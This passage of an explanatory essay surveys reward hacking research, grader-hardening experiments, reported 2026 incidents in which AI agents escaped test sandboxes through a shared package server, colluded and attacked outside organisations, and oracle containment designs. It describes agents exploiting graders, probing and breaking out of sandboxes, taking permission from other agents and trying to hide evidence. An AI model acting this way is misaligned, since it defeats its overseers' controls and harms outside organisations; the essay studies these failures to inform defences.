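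The defender could also learn from failed attacks while the system is running. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update as the adversary searches for an exploit, and FAR.AI thinks this may be easier than building a network that resists every attack from the start. The network would then only need to prevent the same exploit from working repeatedly. However, an agent whose messages become training data can use them to mistrain the filter, and the defender may have no chance to learn after a single successful escape.

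FAR.AI is most hopeful about designs that still work when some helpers fail. The operator could use several helpers that work in different ways, such as one that tests the main system's behaviour and another that examines its internals. The main system would have no access to them, and their results wouldn't feed into its training. An attack that fools one network often fools others, so the helpers' failures wouldn't be fully independent. But only one helper needs to raise the alarm, provided that people then act on it.

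## Whether closing loopholes stops exploitation or moves it

When designers close a loophole in an agent's grader, the agent may start doing the task as intended, or it may look for another loophole, which is known as the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Theory suggests that designers can rarely rule out loopholes in advance, so it matters in practice how agents behave once a particular loophole is gone. Researchers have begun to measure this.

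### A proxy with no loopholes

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true reward. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. If T(π) is the true reward that policy π earns on average and P(π) is its average proxy score, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

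P(π) > P(π′) and T(π) < T(π′)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the owner never rank two choices in opposite orders.

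This changes if the robot can act at random. A policy of cleaning only the attic gets a proxy score of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen, and also cleaning the attic 90% of the time, gets an average proxy score of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. The first policy now scores higher on the proxy, even though it is worse for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in every finite environment. If an agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is because the agent can make tiny changes to how often it does each thing. Unless the proxy and the true reward weigh everything in the same proportions, some change will raise one and lower the other.

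Designers can avoid this result by restricting which policies the agent can choose. If it must choose from a finite set, such as all deterministic policies, some useful proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. But restricting the agent to policies with high proxy scores, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow tiny adjustments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for two policies, the best one under a repaired reward and a trusted reference policy. Switching from the reference policy to the other can't raise the repaired reward while lowering the true one.

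*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability as too restrictive, and they partly agree. Their definition counts a dishwashing agent's proxy as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though an agent is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may therefore never cause trouble. They conclude that designers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation.

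### How much optimisation a proxy can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model increases. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people was too expensive, so the researchers treated one large reward model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller proxy models on its judgements. A language model then wrote n answers, and a proxy picked the one it scored highest.

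They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the language model's original distribution. When the proxy picks the best of n samples, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true reward follows this law:

true reward = d(a − bd)

Here a measures how much optimisation raises the true reward at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that gain. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.2.

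| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | 0.50 |
| about 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5, while the proxy score keeps rising. Someone who saw only the proxy score would think the answers were still improving. Gao and colleagues worked out the law from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then checked that it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

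Larger proxies had a smaller b. In the example, halving b to 0.1 would move the peak to d = 5 and double its height to 2.5. A better grader therefore allows more optimisation, but the true reward still falls eventually. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate grader.

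Designers can also keep repairing the grader during training. Gao and colleagues found a slightly different law for reinforcement learning, and from it they calculated that training a new reward model on fresh feedback k times during the process adds b·d·log k to the final true reward. They didn't test this prediction. With b = 0.2 and d = 5, going from one reward model to two adds about 0.7 points, as does going from 50 to 100, so each repair helps less than the one before.

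*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the KL divergence allowed, performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K. To benefit from doubling K, designers would have to square M, for example from a thousand comparisons to a million.

More capable agents didn't necessarily exploit the proxy more. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its highest true reward at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. But Gao and colleagues thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws may not hold for models that are.

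### Rare but enormous errors

How much harm optimisation does also depends on the size of the grader's worst mistakes. Errors are heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour and becoming no more useful.

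Suppose an agent finds an answer that the grader overrates by 1,000 points and gives it once in every 1,000 answers. Its average score rises by one point, but the other 999 answers are no better. If the agent's original probability of giving such an answer was 1/1,000³, as might happen with a heavy-tailed error, the KL divergence from its original behaviour is only about 0.013. An error of a million points, used once in a million answers, raises the average just as much. If its original probability was 1/1,000,000³, the divergence falls to about 0.00003, so a limit on divergence would hardly restrict this agent.

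With light-tailed errors, using extreme mistakes requires a much larger change because they are so improbable. If the original probability of an error worth x points is e⁻ˣ, both of these strategies have a divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the penalty on divergence can make the true reward as high as we like, provided that the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and that true quality has no upper limit.

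The two reward models the researchers tested seemed light-tailed, although one result was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of more than 13. This is reassuring about those two models, but the errors of real graders are probably related to quality, and future graders could have heavier tails. Designers can remove the tail by capping the score, though an agent could still exploit errors below the cap.

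### Cheating that testers have seen

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried its programming and AI research tasks on people and language models in advance, partly to make the tasks robust to cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that newer models still cheated, by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task set-up. When METR asked, the models identified this as something users didn't want and disavowed it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on one set of research tasks.

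Cheating can be hard to distinguish from an unusual but honest solution. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark, avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is a cheat. But an agent that cheats on these tasks might not cheat on tasks it could pass honestly.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

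| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test of GPT-5.6 used more than 100 programming tasks, each of which would take a person between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which underestimates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

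### Removing the shortcut

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared how often 13 language models used exploits in an ordinary environment and in a hardened version of it. The models had to process data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct files. Nobody told them to cheat, and the instructions didn't mention monitoring. In the ordinary version, the models could read folders containing some of the grader's files, as they can in several public tests. In the hardened version, Thaman removed or protected those files, checked each step and enforced strict output formats.

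| Version | Runs with an exploit | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Hardened | 0.8% | 82.8% |

If the agents had depended on exploits to get correct answers, the second column would probably have fallen further. This is only indirect evidence that they did the work instead, because some exploits never produced correct answers. Thaman also gives a direct example, a task in which o3 was supposed to search a large log but copied the answers from a file intended for the grader. When he removed the file, o3 searched the log.

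He then made the tasks harder without adding loopholes, so that a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase is too small to be significant by itself. Thaman attributes this to agents' tendency to cheat when cheating is simpler than doing the work. Hardening makes cheating more complicated, but designers may have to keep improving the hardening as they give agents harder tasks.

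### Attack and repair

Zhong and colleagues tested a different kind of agent, one with instructions to cheat. Their method for hardening a grader uses three roles, usually all played by language models:

1. A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the grader to block the exploit.
3. A solver does the task honestly, to check that the grader still accepts a proper solution.

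The hacker then attacks the repaired grader, and the process repeats. The hacker can read the grader's code, which partly makes up for the hacker being a weaker model than the agents the grader will later evaluate.

On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, published exploits succeeded in 62% of attempts against the original grader and none against the final one. The success rate of a stronger model working without hints fell from 76% to zero. But the researchers collected these attacks once and replayed them against each version of the grader, so the attackers could not adapt. The hacker in the loop could adapt, and it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

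One of its exploits made a program appear 93,862 times as fast as the standard version by slowing down the standard version. An agent that maximised its average score could gain a lot even if it used such an exploit very rarely, as in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

A grader can also block every attack by rejecting all programs, including honest ones. The final KernelBench grader initially accepted no honest programs from the stronger model, because the repairs had blocked a common feature. The researchers missed this because they had used a single reference program as the solver, and that program didn't use the feature. After they relaxed two repairs, the grader accepted 98% of honest programs and still blocked every replayed attack. On Terminal Bench, a set of varied computing tasks, unhinted attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1%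 to 65.2%.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the method by putting the grader in a separate sandbox, copying only the agent's expected output into it, and checking each repair against a collection of honest solutions. They then let stronger models attack the new graders and adapt to them. The table shows the success rates of Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks after a weaker model hardened the graders.

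| Stage | Attack without help | Attack after reading the grader's code | Honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Grader in separate sandbox | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 rounds of repair | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The first two rounds of repair reduced unaided attacks by 11.8 percentage points, and the last ten by only 1 point. Much of the protection also depends on the agent not seeing the grader's code. Seeing the code made an even greater difference on KernelBench, where Opus 5 never succeeded unaided against the final graders but succeeded 81.1% of the time when it could read the code. An agent that obtains the code, or works out what it probably contains, would find these graders much easier to exploit than an unaided agent would.

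The remaining weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks. Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attacks on 71.6% of Terminal Bench tasks, so more than a quarter withstood all three even though Opus 5 could read the code. If each attack had had an independent 63.1% chance of success, at least one of the three would have succeeded on about 95% of tasks.

In one programming task, the hacker found a new way round the grader after almost every repair. It interfered with the tools that checked the answers, then made up answers for the test cases, then avoided running all the tests. The fixer blocked each of these in turn, and Opus 5 later failed in all three attempts to exploit the repaired grader. Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, based on attacks collected in advance. Closing loopholes moved the exploit several times before the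 attacks stopped working. However, three failures are weak evidence that no exploit remained, since an attacker with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would fail all three times one time in eight.

Some loopholes can't be closed by changing the grader. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must securely erase a file by overwriting it several times. The grader can't inspect the disk itself, so it can't distinguish overwriting from ordinary deletion.

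### Fewer exploits or better hidden ones

These results partly support the view that patches accumulate. Before hardening, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across three collections without help. Afterwards, 201 of those tasks withstood three attempts. Patches can also protect tasks other than the one that prompted them. The repairs to one KernelBench grader came entirely from work on 13 other tasks, so designers don't always have to find each loophole separately.

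The measured rates could also fall because the remaining exploits are harder to detect. Suppose a detector catches 90% of obvious exploits and 20% of subtle ones. The table shows two ways agents might respond to hardening, per 1,000 runs.

| | Obvious exploits | Subtle exploits | Exploits detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 60 | 10 | 56 |
| After, if agents do the task instead | 0 | 10 | 2 |
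| After, if half the obvious exploits become subtle ones | 0 | 40 | 8 |

In the last row, the number of detected exploits falls by 86%, close to the 88% in Thaman's experiment, but the actual number falls by only 43%. Thaman checked 50 runs that his detector had passed and found no missed exploits. This makes a very high rate of missed exploits unlikely, but if 6% of such runs contained one, a sample of 50 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. He expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

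METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. It would worry more if later models seemed to behave much better, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that outsiders can't settle the question with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

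Training could make even a rare exploit common. If an agent used an exploit in 0.8% of 100,000 training runs, it would be rewarded for cheating 800 times. Thaman found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for a model built from the same base with less emphasis on reinforcement learning. He also cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that learned to exploit its programming tasks in training later misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage.

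Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested how their hardened graders affect training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited the environments beforehand and kept checking them as the agents improved. They still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, but others closed loopholes, including several that had given agents access to the answers.

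## How test environments held AI agents in 2026

Developers can keep repairing a grader during training, but a single sandbox failure may be enough for an agent to get out. Between July and November 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had reached other organisations' computers during tests. In some of these tests, someone had left an internet connection open by mistake. OpenAI's case is more useful for judging containment because its agents got past barriers that were in place.

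### What OpenAI's isolation was meant to do

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. In July OpenAI was using it to test GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size that it didn't plan to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. The tests therefore relied more on isolation.

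Each agent worked in its own container, a kind of sandbox that OpenAI created afresh for each run. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately, to prevent unauthorised connections and monitor each model's network activity. An agent that took over its container would still have had to get past the network controls.

The agents also had to install software. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, so that each container wouldn't have to contact the public internet. Artifactory could download packages from the internet, and the containers could get them from Artifactory. Many sandboxes therefore shared one service that was connected to the outside. OpenAI had also given the agents a shared set of login details for it. Artifactory turned out to contain several zero-days, and a flaw in it could defeat the isolation of every sandbox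 that used it.

### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, during training. The table shows what happened between then and 19 July, when OpenAI began to stop the tests.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents at around this time |
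| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory and scanned the internal network | Staff on call investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the break-in, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the route it had found |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again through another unknown flaw | Had restarted the cyber tests on 7 July |
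| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Didn't yet know |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated a new alert and began to stop the tests |

People investigated the alerts that OpenAI's monitoring produced in June and early July. Staff on call in June had seen agents using Artifactory to exchange messages. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant those messages were. Their staff closed the route they had found and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by the early hours of the next day. This closely resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

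On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. It then tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. The two barriers were separate, as OpenAI had intended, and the second held after the first failed. But the agent then got out through Artifactory, which offered a way round both.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to share messages and files through Artifactory, and about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face.

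The agents used login details left exposed on the internet, along with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later and announced this on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The break-in to OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July began with a recently published flaw in the version of the Linux kernel that one machine was running. The agents adapted an existing exploit for the flaw.

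### Why the agents looked for a way out

Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work for longer, and they rarely gave up. These figures don't show how much of the behaviour came from the tasks being unsolved and how much from the long hours agents spent on them.

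The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. According to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of setting up the message board the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the grader to reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores. In the experiments on hardened graders, hiding the grader's code made exploits much less common, but here, not knowing how the grader worked gave the agents a reason to search for clues on other people's computers.

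Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent found it had more control over the machine than the designers intended, used this to change the time, and also received a reward.

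OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. It concluded that the rewards may have contributed to the later attack. This is plausible, but the evidence is a trend within a training run, without a comparison to a model that never received such rewards. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine the earlier incidents in training.

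Some agents read the message board, called the attack unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. One agent stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted the word "GO". Training an agent to respect limits may therefore not be enough if it accepts permission from other agents.

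### Safeguards that might have helped

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the simpler set-up it uses for research. This is evidence that the models' behaviour depends heavily on how people run them. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't report how far the rate usually falls.

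Even a 100-fold reduction might not be enough when there are so many agents. Suppose 1 in 100 agents would try to break out in the research set-up and 1 in 10,000 in the product set-up. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attempts would fall from 200 to two, but there would still be an 86% chance of at least one. If an agent succeeded, it could share its method with the others.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI got better at detecting this kind of behaviour after the incident. An alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the agents, which nobody did in June.

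The isolation between customers at Modal, a cloud computing company, is a more direct example of a barrier that seems to have held. One customer was running an application that anyone could use without logging in. OpenAI's agents gained full control inside that customer's container, but Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The container's open internet connection let the agents attack Hugging Face from there, so they may have had little reason to break out.

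### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where its research agents run. This is a stronger fix than the one in early July because it removes the route instead of patching its known flaws. Mozilla made a similar choice when it redesigned part of Firefox's sandbox to block a whole type of attack.

OpenAI describes several other changes, some of them still under way:

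- High-risk code has to run inside a virtual machine, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and an independent set around the cluster.
- High-risk tests can't reach the internet, even through another service, except for a restricted service that provides stored copies of web pages for certain tasks.
- OpenAI's own models regularly search the research systems for flaws.
- Monitors read the reasoning of the most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests.
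- Training increasingly rewards a model for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely.

In June, OpenAI staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false. This will cause some unnecessary interruptions, and the rule will work only if managers accept them.

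Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full test of the repairs. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine them. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their account, though they state that it removed nothing important beyond what they note in the text. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether a developer's repairs fix the root causes, which could take weeks or months.

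OpenAI has since disclosed more cases. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026), published on 6 November, described an internal model that tried to reach the internet after the connection its sandbox provided had failed. This was an attempt rather than an escape, and it fits OpenAI's finding that models in training were especially likely to probe their surroundings when a tool they expected to use didn't work. A fault in a sandbox can therefore give an agent a reason to test the rest of it.

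OpenAI still relies on sandboxes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, assigns them to the research stage and adds alignment tests and close monitoring once staff start to use a model.

### Tests with the internet left on

Anthropic disclosed in July, Meta in August and Google in September that their models had accessed real computer systems without permission during tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that all three companies blamed misconfigured tests that were connected to the internet. In Meta's case, Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models, made the mistake. Meta's model exploited a flaw in another company's service and changed that company's internal systems.

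*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts the Anthropic and Meta cases as escapes from test environments, but Meta said its case didn't involve a sandbox escape. Meta's description is more useful for judging barriers, because using an open connection doesn't show that a model could get past a closed one. The distinction makes little difference to the company whose systems the model changed.

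The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, left internet access on in 122 test runs. Cross reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of them, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%. Constantin (2026) reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that the cases the institute and OpenAI disclosed on a single day in August included an agent that used fake identities to plant malware and another that broke into a real website.

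These runs suggest that a company should expect an incident if it leaves a connection open over many runs, but they didn't test a closed barrier.

In October the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the task was to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems that were supposedly part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. About 40 agents probed Epoch's live website for private information, and some pretended to be Epoch staff.

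When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and reconnected to the real site. After the researchers blocked direct access to the real site, agents tried to reach it through other services. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this independently. The agents' instructions make the experiment a poor guide to ordinary use, but it suggests that an impossible task and pressure to continue can produce similar behaviour in another company's model.

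### Ordinary lapses or a more capable opponent

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which his office describes as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes him as blaming a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. No court has yet tested the allegations.

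Known security practices would probably have prevented the attack. The agents shared login details, a service inside their environment could reach the internet, and staff let a suspicious test continue. Security engineers have standard remedies for all three problems. If OpenAI had also filled Artifactory with packages in advance and then disconnected it from the internet, the agents couldn't have got out through it, even with its unknown flaws. OpenAI concludes that limiting access, isolating systems and requiring strong authentication are as important as ever.

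The other explanation is that organisations will always make some mistakes, and that agents have become good enough to find them. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports results from *SandboxEscapeBench*, a set of 18 escape tasks. Leading models reliably exploited common misconfigurations, and Claude Mythos Preview later saturated the public tasks. The researchers had planted a known type of flaw in each task, but during development models also found four escape routes that the researchers had left open by accident, even though they were specialists. Two of these routes depended on default login details that nobody had changed.

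Other evidence suggests that mistakes are common. Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews 39 papers on agent security. One of them tested 1,709 published lists of forbidden commands and found that between 69% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. This supports Arbital's advice to list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. Rashidi also finds that none of the enforcement methods in these papers deals with errors by the person who writes the rules. Researchers hardly ever compare isolation designs with access controls on a shared test, according to the review.

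Both explanations can be true, because the number of incidents depends on how often people make mistakes and how often agents find them. Suppose a company runs 200 tests a year and makes a serious mistake in 2% of them. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding and using each mistake, the company has about a 4% chance of an incident that year. If the agent's chance rises to 50%, the company's rises to about 87%, even though its staff are no more careless. Making mistakes a tenth as often would reduce this to about 18%. To get back to 4%, the company would have to make them about a fiftieth as often.

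I think the 2026 evidence fits this pattern. The lapses were ordinary, and known practice could have prevented many of them, but companies now have much less room for error. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

We can't judge how reliable the barriers are from the number of disclosed incidents. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September that they might have been affected by its models, and its review was continuing. To estimate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many tests ran without an incident and how many of those had a properly closed barrier. The count could also rise while a company's barriers improve, because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

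## Whether a contained system's answers can be used safely

The companies could have avoided most of the incidents of 2026 by cutting every connection between their agents and the outside world, but then nobody would have learned anything from the agents. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in 2010, when he considered developing AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out. He concluded that a leakproof world was impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe an AI to get any use from it, and what they observe can influence what they do next, including whether they let it out.

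Chalmers thought people would also have to stop information from getting in. An AI that had read human writing could learn enough psychology to work out what would make its observers release it, even if they only watched it. Language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, so they already fail this condition before they are put in a sandbox.

He still recommended simulated worlds for early systems, because an imperfect barrier may hold a weaker AI while people study it. If the AI seemed benign, they could allow limited communication first and wider access later. Until then, its usefulness would depend on which answers people could safely accept.

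### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling one and found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. A shorter paper by Armstrong, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that oracles are still safer than AI that acts freely. A box with no machinery inside rules out many physical escapes. People with opposed values could also agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas they would disagree about what a free AI should do.

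The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* records the objection that picking out true beliefs from the many false ones is itself a form of optimisation. On this view, an oracle is still an optimiser, and it acts by giving answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pessimistically assume that an oracle can be arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer, even from a perfect box. They propose two designs to prevent this, one that removes the oracle's reason to give the dangerous answer and one that removes the answer from its options.

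### Rewards only for unread answers

The first design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows:

1. The oracle writes an answer.
2. A random process occasionally hides the answer from people, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

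Let F be the quantity the oracle has to predict and o its answer. I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. With a common scoring rule, the reward is:

reward = I × −(F − o)²

The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. In practice, designers would add a constant to the reward so that an accurate answer earned more than zero. A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing, because the reward is fixed before anyone reads it. The boxed myopic agent relies on similar timing, since its rewards stop before the door opens.

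The design also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 when nobody read the prediction, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions could predict 10.5, and this would come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if people read this prediction.

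The network's error fell to zero for erased answers but not for published ones. The design's drawback is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Such an answer can still be useful as a warning. If the oracle predicts that a neglected bridge will collapse, people can repair it and prevent the collapse. But they can't use the oracle to find out what will happen if they follow its advice.

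Erasures also make training slow and laborious. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people have to test the treatment themselves after each erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. They can't put the same question to a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict how they would react to the second one's answer. If one answer in 100 is erased, 100,000 questions produce only 1,000 training examples.

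*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variation in which erasures happen only in the world model the agent uses for planning, so operators don't have to discard real answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) supports the basic reasoning with a causal diagram in which the actual state of the world doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

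However, the argument fails if the oracle can manipulate the automatic system that grades its answers. The design also does not limit the length of an answer. If training produced an oracle with some other goal, it could write whatever served that goal.

### An information budget

The second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This limits an oracle whatever its goal, but nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be.

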